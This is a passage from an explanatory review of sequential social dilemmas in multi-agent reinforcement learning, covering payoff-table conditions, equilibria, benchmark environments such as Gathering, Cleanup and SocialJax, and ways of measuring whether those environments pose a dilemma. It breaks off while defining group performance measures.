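# Sequential social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what the benchmark assumes and shows about cooperation

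## What is a sequential social dilemma?

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which all the players do better if everyone cooperates, but each has a reason not to. The players are usually reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that try actions, receive numerical rewards, and shift towards the actions that earned more. Researchers put several agents in a simulated world, let each pursue its own reward, and see whether they cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), all then at DeepMind, introduced the term in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They based it on the much older two-player payoff table and kept the table's test for a dilemma almost unchanged.

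### The payoff table

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) retell the story in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the research. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two.

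Testifying saves a suspect one year whatever the other does. If the other keeps quiet, the suspect serves no time instead of one year, and if the other testifies, two years instead of three. So both testify, and both serve a year longer than if both had kept quiet.

Strip out the story and what remains is a choice between cooperating (staying silent) and defecting (testifying), with four possible payoffs to each player:

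| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | R, the reward for mutual cooperation | S, the sucker's payoff |
| **I defect** | T, the temptation payoff | P, the punishment for mutual defection |

Leibo and colleagues count such a table as a social dilemma when it satisfies four inequalities, which they took from earlier work by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
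2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Some reason to defect exists.

The paper's prisoner's dilemma has payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. It meets the first three conditions for a social dilemma because R > P (3 > 1), R > S (3 > 0) and 2R > T + S (6 > 4). The fourth condition requires T > R or P > S, and here both hold (4 > 3 and 1 > 0).

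Without the condition 2R > T + S, steady mutual cooperation might not be the best a pair can do. If T rises from 4 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Alternating is then the better joint plan, and it starts to be misleading to call one of the two moves "cooperation".

The last condition covers two motives for defecting, which Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear. Greed applies when T > R, because a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. Fear applies when P > S, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, and two other classic games have one each. The payoffs below are also from Leibo and colleagues.

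| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R)? | Fear (P > S)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each driver does better by driving on if the other swerves, but if the other drives on, swerving is better than crashing (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay does better by staying too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, but one who doubts the other has a reason to leave. With these payoffs, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or leave expects 2 from either choice.

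This difference affects how to produce cooperation, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect in the Stag Hunt but does have one in Chicken.

### Equilibrium, and what repetition changes

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches from it alone drops from 1 to 0, whereas a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which players choose without randomizing, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Chicken also has two such equilibria, and in each, one player drives on and earns 4 while the other swerves and earns 1.

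If the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. This allows for reciprocity, treating others as they have treated you. The simplest reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because no later round follows. Their choices in the round before can't change that outcome, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it requires a known final round, or at least a known upper limit on the number of rounds. They usually avoid it by assuming that the game continues after each round only with some probability, or that players value later payoffs less than earlier ones, which is nearly equivalent mathematically.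 The symbol γ denotes that probability or discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how patient the players are, as measured by the discount factor γ. Suppose two players use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Continued cooperation gives each player R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). With the 2017 payoffs, cooperation is worth 6 and defection 5 at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.2 cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 4.25. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the break-even value of γ as (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/3 here.

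Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, so a player can also try alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-tat deters this if γ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is also 1/3 in this table. The thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat generally differ. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, where T is raised to 5, the threshold is 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

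Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium, but not the only one. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, since neither gains by cooperating with someone who will never respond. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that, if the players are patient enough, practically any achievable pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the other player could hold them to. In the table above, that minimum is 1. In one such equilibrium, both players cooperate in half the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest, for averages of 3.5 and 1.5. Both do better than under permanent defection, so even the player who gets less has something to lose by abandoning the arrangement.

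Garrido-Merchán concludes from this that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated prisoner's dilemma tells us almost nothing. We need to know which equilibrium they reached, and that depends on how they learn, how much they remember and how heavily they discount future rewards.

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation mostly to winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, but that reputation has slipped. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the earlier tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoff values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's format. Learners in a repeated dilemma may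 reciprocate, but one cannot assume that they will learn to do so, or that they will do so by playing tit-for-tat.

### From single moves to whole policies

In the payoff table, cooperating is a single choice. Very little cooperation outside the laboratory works this way. People who share a fishery decide whether to go out, choose where to cast, watch what the other boats are doing, and repeat all of this for years, so no single action is "defection". Leibo and colleagues wanted a model in which cooperating takes time and skill but the underlying conflict of interest stays the same, so they used the Markov game, a standard object in multi-agent learning.

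A Markov game has a set of states. Each state describes everything relevant about the world at a given moment. In a grid world, the state includes where each player stands and where the food is. At every step, all players act at once. Their joint action and the current state determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An ordinary payoff table is the special case with only one state, which every player can see.

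In the larger games, the players usually see only part of the state, which is called partial observation. Each agent in the 2017 experiments saw a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side, so a rival might be just out of view. An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for each observation.

The return is what the agent is trying to maximise, the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

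return to player *i* = expected value of r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here r(*t*) is the player's reward at step *t*, and γ is the same discount factor as before, now applied at every step. The 2017 experiments used a default γ of 0.99, which makes a reward a hundred steps away count for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The thresholds from the repeated table do not carry over directly. A γ of 1/3 per round of the prisoner's dilemma does not determine the γ per step needed for patience in a grid world, where a defection may take dozens of steps to carry out and longer to punish.

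In the formal set-up of Leibo and colleagues, a policy depends only on the current observation. An agent with such a policy cannot play tit-for-tat in the plain repeated matrix game, because it has no record of the other player's last move. It can do somewhat better in a spatial game, where the current scene may show traces of the past, such as a stripped patch of food or an approaching rival, but it can reciprocate only what is visible. Garrido-Merchán makes the more general point that an experiment comparing an agent with memory to one without it may be comparing the strategies each can express, even if the experimenters meant to compare their learning rules.

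The 2017 experiments used independent learners. Each agent learned its policy from its own observations and rewards and treated the other agent as part of the environment, like the walls and food. Leibo and colleagues present this as an extra assumption that makes learning tractable, and describe it as a kind of bounded rationality in which agents do not reason about one another's learning. The assumption is correct if the other agent's policy is fixed, but not if the other agent is also learning.

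### The 2017 definition

With these pieces in place the definition is short. A sequential social dilemma is a triple (M, Π^C, Π^D). M is a Markov game. Π^C and Π^D are two sets of policies with no member in common; policies in Π^C count as cooperation and policies in Π^D count as defection. Take a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D, start the game from a state *s*, and let V₁(C, D) stand for player 1's expected return when player 1 follows C and player 2 follows D. The four outcomes are then:

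- R(s) = V₁(C, C) = V₂(C, C)
- P(s) = V₁(D, D) = V₂(D, D)
- S(s) = V₁(C, D) = V₂(D, C)
- T(s) = V₁(D, C) = V₂(C, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if the four returns from at least one state satisfy the four inequalities above. Leibo and colleagues call the two-by-two table of these returns an empirical payoff matrix. In effect, it treats each player as choosing once, at the outset, whether to behave cooperatively or uncooperatively throughout.

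Because one state is enough, a game can qualify even if most of its situations contain no conflict. Whether it qualifies also depends on the two sets of policies, so the same grid world can be a dilemma under one choice of sets but not another. Later papers often omit these sets. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), for example, applies the term to the partially observable Markov game itself, without mentioning policy sets in its formal statement. This shorthand is convenient, but it leaves the choice of sets unstated.

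The original definition also does not specify whether the inequalities must hold for every pair of policies drawn from the two sets or only for some pair. In practice, researchers average over many pairings, which is reasonable, but an average can satisfy the inequalities while particular pairs violate them.

The sequential model is needed because two games can produce the same payoff table and still be very different to learn. Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's dilemma payoffs in both of their games, Gathering (collecting apples) and Wolfpack (hunting prey), yet cooperation was easier to learn than defection in one and harder in the other. Changing R, S, T and P cannot capture this difference, because both moves in the table are equally easy to make.

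### Cooperation by degrees

When cooperation is a property of a policy, it comes in degrees. A player may attack a rival constantly, occasionally, or only when food runs short. The inequalities require two categories, cooperation and defection, so Leibo and colleagues sort policies by a measure of social behaviour, a number α for each policy, such as how often it attacks. They place policies with α below a chosen threshold in Π^C and those with α above a second, higher threshold in Π^D.

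Suppose the thresholds are attacks on 2 per cent and 10 per cent of steps. A policy that attacks on 5 per cent of steps then belongs to neither set. Leibo and colleagues state that the two sets need not cover all possible policies. The gap usefully limits the comparison to behaviours that clearly differ, but the payoff matrix then describes only the two ends of a range. It may give little information about the middle, where learning agents can easily end up.

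The choice of thresholds affects whether a game counts as a sequential social dilemma. Lowering the upper threshold to 4 per cent adds milder policies to the defecting set, which changes the average returns, so an inequality that held narrowly may no longer hold.

Reciprocal policies are hard to classify with any such measure. An agent that attacks only after being attacked will look peaceful beside a peaceful partner and aggressive beside an aggressive one. Its α depends on both policies, yet the definition gives each policy a single value. It isn't obvious which set tit-for-tat belongs in, or whether it belongs in either. This seems a real limitation for a benchmark about cooperation, because reciprocity is the main way repetition makes cooperation stable.

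Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, also find it hard to judge how far a given policy cooperates, and look at the result instead. They treat a group as fully cooperative when its total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the total. This avoids choosing a behaviour to count, but it describes the group rather than its individual members. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does not label policies or groups as cooperative at all. It defines a Markov game as a social dilemma if the game's worst Nash equilibrium yields a lower total return than the best the players could jointly achieve. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, these totals are 2 and 6. Applying this definition requires knowing the equilibria, and in a large game finding them is far harder than playing two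 sets of policies against each other.

### Both players get the same table

The four equations in the definition assume that payoffs are symmetric, so swapping the players changes nothing. Each equation sets a return to player 1 equal to a return to player 2. Both players receive the same R when both cooperate, and whichever player defects alone receives the same T. If one player earned more than the other from mutual cooperation, R(s) would have no single value and the inequalities could not be written in this form.

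The assumption of symmetry is older than the grid worlds. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) points out that Macy and Flache, from whom the inequalities come, studied the symmetric versions of the three classic games. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still defines social dilemmas as symmetrical two-player games.

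The equalities hold when the two players' starting positions are equivalent, or on average when the players are assigned to positions at random. Identical rules alone are not sufficient, because if one agent starts beside the food and the other starts across the map, their returns will differ even when both follow the same policy.

Nothing about a social dilemma requires any of this. Each inequality compares one player's payoff with another payoff to the same player, so one can state them separately for each. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, do exactly that. In their example one of the two prisoners has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence. With years in prison as negative numbers, the payoffs are:

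| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offender | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Prisoner with a record | −6 | −8 | −5 | −7 |

Each row meets all four conditions, and both greed and fear are present. But the first-time offender does better when betrayed (−3) than the other prisoner does when he gets away with betrayal (−5). Demir and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric when at least one of the four returns differs between players in some state where the inequalities hold for everyone.

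Players can differ in their motives as well as in the size of their payoffs. For example, one player might have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) and the other the Stag Hunt payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1). The first player gains by defecting whatever the second does. The second would rather cooperate if the first did, but expects the first to defect and so defects too. Each gets 1, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 and 4 respectively. This is a social dilemma by any ordinary standard, but the 2017 equations don't cover it.

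Extensions of the definition relax this to varying degrees. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extend the definition to any number of players. They compare the average return of cooperators with that of defectors, given how many players cooperate, and drop the condition 2R > T + S. This version allows unequal players, but averaging hides the differences between them. Willis and colleagues allow for players with different stakes by stating the conditions player by player: the group's total return rises whenever any player switches to cooperation, every player does better by defecting in at least one situation, and every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

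Symmetric payoffs are separate from symmetric learning. The 2017 definition concerns the game and two sets of policies, and it contains no learning rule. Its inequalities hold or fail regardless of whether an algorithm produced the policies or a programmer wrote them by hand. Experimenters choose how the agents learn, and they commonly give every agent the same learning rule and settings, which can itself affect whether the agents cooperate. In the study that Izquierdo and colleagues replicated, Macy and Flache gave their two players the same payoffs, the same learning rate and the same aspiration level, which is the payoff above which a player counts an outcome as satisfactory. They could have made the payoffs unequal without changing the learning settings, or the reverse. For example, two identical learners can play the unequal prisoners' table, and a fast learner can play a slow one in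 the ordinary game with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

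## Which environments are used, and how is it checked that they pose a dilemma?

The 2017 definition requires a Markov game and two sets of policies. For the game, researchers often use one of five small grid worlds: Gathering, Wolfpack, the Coin Game, Commons Harvest and Cleanup. To get the policies, they train some agents under conditions that favour cooperation and others under conditions that favour selfishness. They then have the agents play one another and compare the returns.

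### Gathering, Wolfpack and the Coin Game

In Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and each apple reappears a fixed number of steps after it is collected. At each step a player can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but a player who removes the rival can collect apples alone until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues, who designed the game, count peaceful collecting as cooperation and frequent use of the beam as defection.

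The apples in Gathering return on a timer, so the players cannot use them up. The waste comes from fighting rather than over-use, although *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* classifies Gathering as a common-pool resource game.

In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the premise that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Hunting alone counts as defection, and Leibo and colleagues measure cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. The wolves can cooperate by meeting first and hunting together, or one can find the prey and wait for the other.

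*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game under the name Coins. A red player and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour.

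Suppose 100 coins appear, half of each colour, and players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first. If both cooperate, each earns 50 points. If both are greedy and go for every coin, each collects 50 coins but loses 2 points for each of the 25 coins of its own colour that the other took, which leaves 0. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) also gives an expected score of zero for two greedy players. If only one player is greedy, it collects 50 coins of its own colour and 25 of the other's, scoring 75, while the cooperator scores 25 − 50 = −25. These are prisoner's dilemma payoffs (R = 50, S = −25, T = 75, P = 0).

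*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the game, along with four repeated matrix games, to test its learning method. The grid size and the way coins appear vary between papers. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a new coin appears only after a player takes the current one. *D3C* (2020) uses a 5 × 5 grid on which coins of both colours appear at random, and *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) uses an 8 × 8 grid.

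One difference was a programming error. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that in the original code for the 2017 opponent-learning experiments, the red player always got the coin when both players reached it at the same time. This gave red an advantage in a game that was supposed to treat the two players alike. According to the 2022 paper, bugs like this one make the original results irreproducible.

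### Restraint in Harvest, provision in Cleanup

Commons Harvest, or Harvest, is a game about using up a resource. Players again earn 1 per apple, but an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many uncollected apples lie within two squares. Once a patch is bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. A player who takes an apple gets all the benefit, while the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone later. Defecting therefore means harvesting as fast as possible, down to the last apple in a patch, and cooperating means leaving some.

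Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used this game with groups of twelve agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Later versions changed the regrowth rates. One of these is in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software suite of nine environments. The table gives the probability per step that an apple grows back.

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
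|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With a single apple nearby, the average wait for another is 100 steps in the 2017 version, 200 in the 2018 version and 1,000 in SocialJax, so over-harvesting is a much more serious mistake in SocialJax than in the other two.

The versions also differ in how players can punish one another. In the 2017 game, a beam removes its target for 25 steps but does not directly change anyone's score. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fine that subtracts 1 from the user's score and 50 from the target's.

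Cleanup, spelled Clean Up in SocialJax and some other work, is about providing a resource. Apples grow in an orchard, but waste building up in a river some distance away slows their growth and, at a high enough level, stops it. A player can leave the orchard and clear waste with a cleaning beam, but the new apples go to whoever is there to pick them. Defecting means staying in the orchard and letting others clean.

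In the version by Hughes and colleagues, cleaning takes time but carries no penalty. Each episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. In SocialJax, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* deducts 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, so agents that clean lose points as well as time they could spend collecting apples.

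Hughes and colleagues call Harvest a commons dilemma, in which people must give up a private benefit that depletes a shared resource. They call Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which people must make a personal sacrifice to provide a shared resource. In both games, the selfish choice brings an immediate reward but harms the group later.

An agent that wanders about without having learned anything can be mistaken for a restrained one in Harvest, because it takes few apples, and for a free-rider in Cleanup, because it contributes almost nothing. Cleanup also makes cooperation hard to discover by trial and error. Willis and colleagues found that with the default settings pollution builds up faster than one agent can clear it, so an agent that tries cleaning on its own may see no apples as a result.

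### Estimating a payoff matrix

For two players, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four returns R, S, T and P as follows.

1. They trained agents in settings that encourage one behaviour or the other. For Gathering, the cooperators came from settings with plentiful apples and short exclusions, and the defectors from settings with scarce apples and long exclusions. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from settings with a large capture radius and a large bonus for hunting together.
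2. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each side and had them play one episode in every combination.
3. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeated the draw until the averages settled.
4. They checked the averages against the four inequalities, and classified each game by its greed (T − R) and fear (P − S).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two cooperators in Gathering collect 40 apples each. Two defectors keep knocking each other out and collect 22 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector collects 52 and the cooperator 10. Then R = 40, S = 10, T = 52 and P = 22. The first three inequalities hold (40 > 22, 40 > 10 and 80 > 62). Greed (52 − 40) and fear (22 − 10) are both 12. Since both are positive, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

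If apples reappear so fast that fighting wastes time, and the same policies give R = 60, S = 58, T = 57 and P = 55, then greed and fear are both −3. The map, the actions and the beam are the same, but a player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the estimate for many settings of each game. In both games, some settings qualified as social dilemmas and others did not. Most of the qualifying Gathering settings were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced examples of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Calling Gathering a social dilemma is therefore imprecise unless the respawn and exclusion times are given.

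The estimates are also averages over noisy episodes. If the standard deviation of returns across episodes is 10 apples and T exceeds R by only 1, it takes about 800 episodes in each of the two cells before that gap is twice its standard error.

The procedure also plays policies in settings where they did not train, which can distort the matrix. A cooperator trained where apples are plentiful may do badly where they are scarce because it never learned to search for food or dodge a beam. Its lack of skill then lowers S and makes fear look stronger, although the matrix is supposed to measure conflict of interest.

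### Schelling diagrams

With more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. Perolat and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. Hughes and colleagues later based their definition of a dilemma with any number of players on this diagram. The invented figures below are for a Cleanup-like game with five players.

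| Number of others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My return if I clean | 2 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| My return if I don't | 0 | 6 | 24 | 38 | 44 |

Hughes and colleagues require that universal cooperation pay more than universal defection (28 > 0) and more than being the only cooperator (28 > 2), and that players have a motive to defect, either greed or fear. Greed means that defecting pays more when enough others cooperate, as it does here (44 > 28). Fear means that defecting pays more when few others cooperate, but here it pays less (0 < 2). The game therefore meets these conditions, with greed as the only motive, as in Chicken.

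According to the table, a group that chooses between these two policies would settle at exactly two cleaners. A cleaner who stopped would earn 6 instead of 10, and a non-cleaner who started would earn 20 instead of 24. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The group earns 92 in total, whereas it would earn 140 with five cleaners.

With four cleaners, however, the group earns 148, because someone is free to pick apples full time. A fifth cleaner lowers the total. This violates the first condition that Willis and colleagues set for a social dilemma, that the total must rise whenever anyone switches to cooperation, although the same figures meet another published definition.

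To draw a diagram for a real game, experimenters have to produce both cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues did this by altering the environment. They made cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their individual rewards. Willis and colleagues also trained defectors on their individual rewards, but their cooperators received a share of one another's rewards.

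As a result, "defector" means different things in different studies. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, defectors cannot clean, even when no apples are growing. In Willis and colleagues' version, they can, but they usually wait until the river is dirtier. A diagram drawn with agents that cannot clean overstates the harm self-interested agents would do, because self-interested agents have good reason to clean a little when no apples are growing.

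The diagram can also change as agents learn. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that use the beam in Harvest with agents that don't, at two points in training. After 500 episodes, each additional player who gave up the beam lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, using the beam gave a player a higher return however many others used it, so the equilibrium was for all twelve players to use it. The group did best when seven players abstained. With more than five abstainers, each additional one helped the remaining beam users and hurt the other abstainers. The rules were the same at both points, so the diagrams depend on the agents' learned policies as much as on the game.

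### What SocialJax found

SocialJax is the broadest application of this check. Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each of their nine environments, averaging over 30 episodes, and concluded that all nine are social dilemmas. They also assigned each environment to a classic type of dilemma, but these labels don't always match the diagrams.

| Environment | Cooperating means | Label | Motive in the diagram |
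|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | taking only one's own colour | Prisoner's dilemma | fear |
| Commons Harvest (three maps) | leaving apples to regrow | Tragedy of the commons | fear |
| Clean Up | clearing the river | Tragedy of the commons | greed |
| Coop Mining | mining gold jointly, not iron alone | Stag Hunt | mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | eating mushrooms that reward others | Chicken | fear |
| Gift Refinement | giving away tokens, which triples them | Stag Hunt | fear |
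| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | collecting "cooperate" tokens | Prisoner's dilemma | mainly greed |

In the environments that show fear, an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, as in a Stag Hunt, where the problem is trust. This is odd for Coins, because its rules should create greed. A player whose partner collects only coins of its own colour can pick up a wrong-coloured coin in its path, gaining a point and losing nothing. The most likely explanation is that the trained defectors weren't very good at exploiting cooperators. If so, the diagram understates the temptation to defect.

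Mushrooms is a harder case because Willis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a similar game, Externality Mushrooms, which they found is not a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone equally, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Over a whole episode, even a selfish agent gains by eating green, because the others will then eat green too.

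The standard algorithm missed this when all the agents started learning together, and found it only when Willis and colleagues began with one agent and added the rest gradually. They used the agents trained this way as cooperators, although these agents were also maximising only their own rewards. The group's total reward was highest with one defector, and each agent generally earned more reward by cooperating.

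The two versions have slightly different rules, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the selfish agents in SocialJax may have failed to learn what was best for themselves. A Schelling diagram can't show whether an agent defects because it gains by doing so or because it never learned something better.

SocialJax is fast because it simulates thousands of copies of a game at once, using JAX, a Google library that runs Python code on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues measured 3.4 million steps per second for 4,096 copies of Coins, compared with 12,000 for one copy of the original program. For Clean Up, the figures were 610,000 and 2,700. A single copy of a game runs more slowly in SocialJax than in the original program.

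Guo and colleagues report that training is at least 50 times as fast in SocialJax as in Melting Pot, an older suite that also tests agents with unfamiliar partners. A billion steps of Coins take under 3 hours in SocialJax, against about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training library. They estimated the Melting Pot times from its measured speed rather than running it for a billion steps. The tasks also differ somewhat, because Melting Pot's agents see pixels and SocialJax's agents see a grid of numbers.

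### How self-interested can the agents be?

The checks so far show whether there is a dilemma but not how severe it is. Willis and colleagues measure the severity by asking how much of their own reward agents can keep before cooperation stops paying. Each agent keeps a share *s* and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* players, an agent then receives

*s* × (own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

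At *s* = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at *s* = 1/*n* they all receive the same amount. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every player still prefers to cooperate, so a low level means a severe dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 after the exchange and defecting gives 4*s*, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.75. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4(1 − *s*) and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is again better if *s* is below 0.75. Players can therefore keep almost three quarters of their own reward and still do better by cooperating.

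Nobody can calculate this threshold directly in a grid world, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training seven selfish agents and then lowering *s* in steps as training continued. They looked for the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had seen. The estimates were between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. This means agents cooperated in Commons Harvest once another player's apple was worth two fifths as much to them as their own, and in Clean Up once it was worth half as much.

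The difference between the two games depends on the significance threshold. At *s* = 0.29 in Clean Up, the total was 4,173, compared with a best of 4,613 (p = 0.06). Willis and colleagues counted this as worse because they had set their threshold at 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest.

The estimates also depend on the learners. Agents that started from single-player training, and had not settled into selfish play, reached cooperation at a somewhat higher *s*. In Commons Harvest, "the best they had seen" was not very good, since seven agents sharing all their rewards collected less than one agent playing alone.

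Guo and colleagues similarly looked for the least sharing that gave at least 95 per cent of the best return. In their open version of Harvest, only complete sharing met this threshold, though agents that valued another's apple at three quarters of their own reached 94 per cent. The maps, regrowth rates and criteria all differ between the studies, so a self-interest level applies only to the version of the game and the training method used to measure it.

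### Two policies are not the whole game

A payoff matrix covers only the policies in it, even if the payoffs are measured perfectly. The invented Gathering matrix above had R = 40, S = 10, T = 52 and P = 22, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players can choose only between its two policies. Suppose we add a retaliator, which collects peacefully until someone attacks and then fights back. The entries are the returns to the player choosing the row.

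| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| **Defector** | 52 | 22 | 24 |
| **Retaliator** | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Two retaliators get 40 each, and one who switches to defecting drops to 24. So peaceful play is now an equilibrium, although none of the original four numbers has changed. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who switches to retaliating gets 20 instead of 22. In another game, a policy outside the table might earn more against a defector than defection does, which would remove that equilibrium.

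Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no pair of fully cooperative policies is an equilibrium. But they note that other policies that remember what the partner did can earn the same payoffs by cooperating in practice and threatening to stop if the partner stops.

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* tested agents that switch between cooperating and defecting in Coins depending on how well they are doing. These agents kept cooperating with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and avoided being exploited by selfish players. A prisoner's dilemma in the empirical matrix therefore shows that unconditional cooperators can be exploited, but not that self-interested agents must end up defecting.

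Whether an environment poses a dilemma also depends on who chooses the players' actions. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a language model writes one program that controls all the players in Cleanup or Gathering, with the aim of getting a good result for the group. Víctor Gallego, the author, points out that this turns the dilemma into a joint scheduling problem, because no player decides separately whether to cooperate. Both environments passed the usual checks, but good results in this setup don't show that self-interested agents cooperate.

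### Scoring a group

Once agents are playing, researchers need to judge how well the group does. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can do this when interests conflict, and proposed four measures, which later work has widely adopted. For *N* players and an episode of *T* steps, they are:

- Efficiency: the group's total reward divided by *T*.
- Equality: 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In symbols, it is 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2*N* ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is player *i*'s return and the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs of players.
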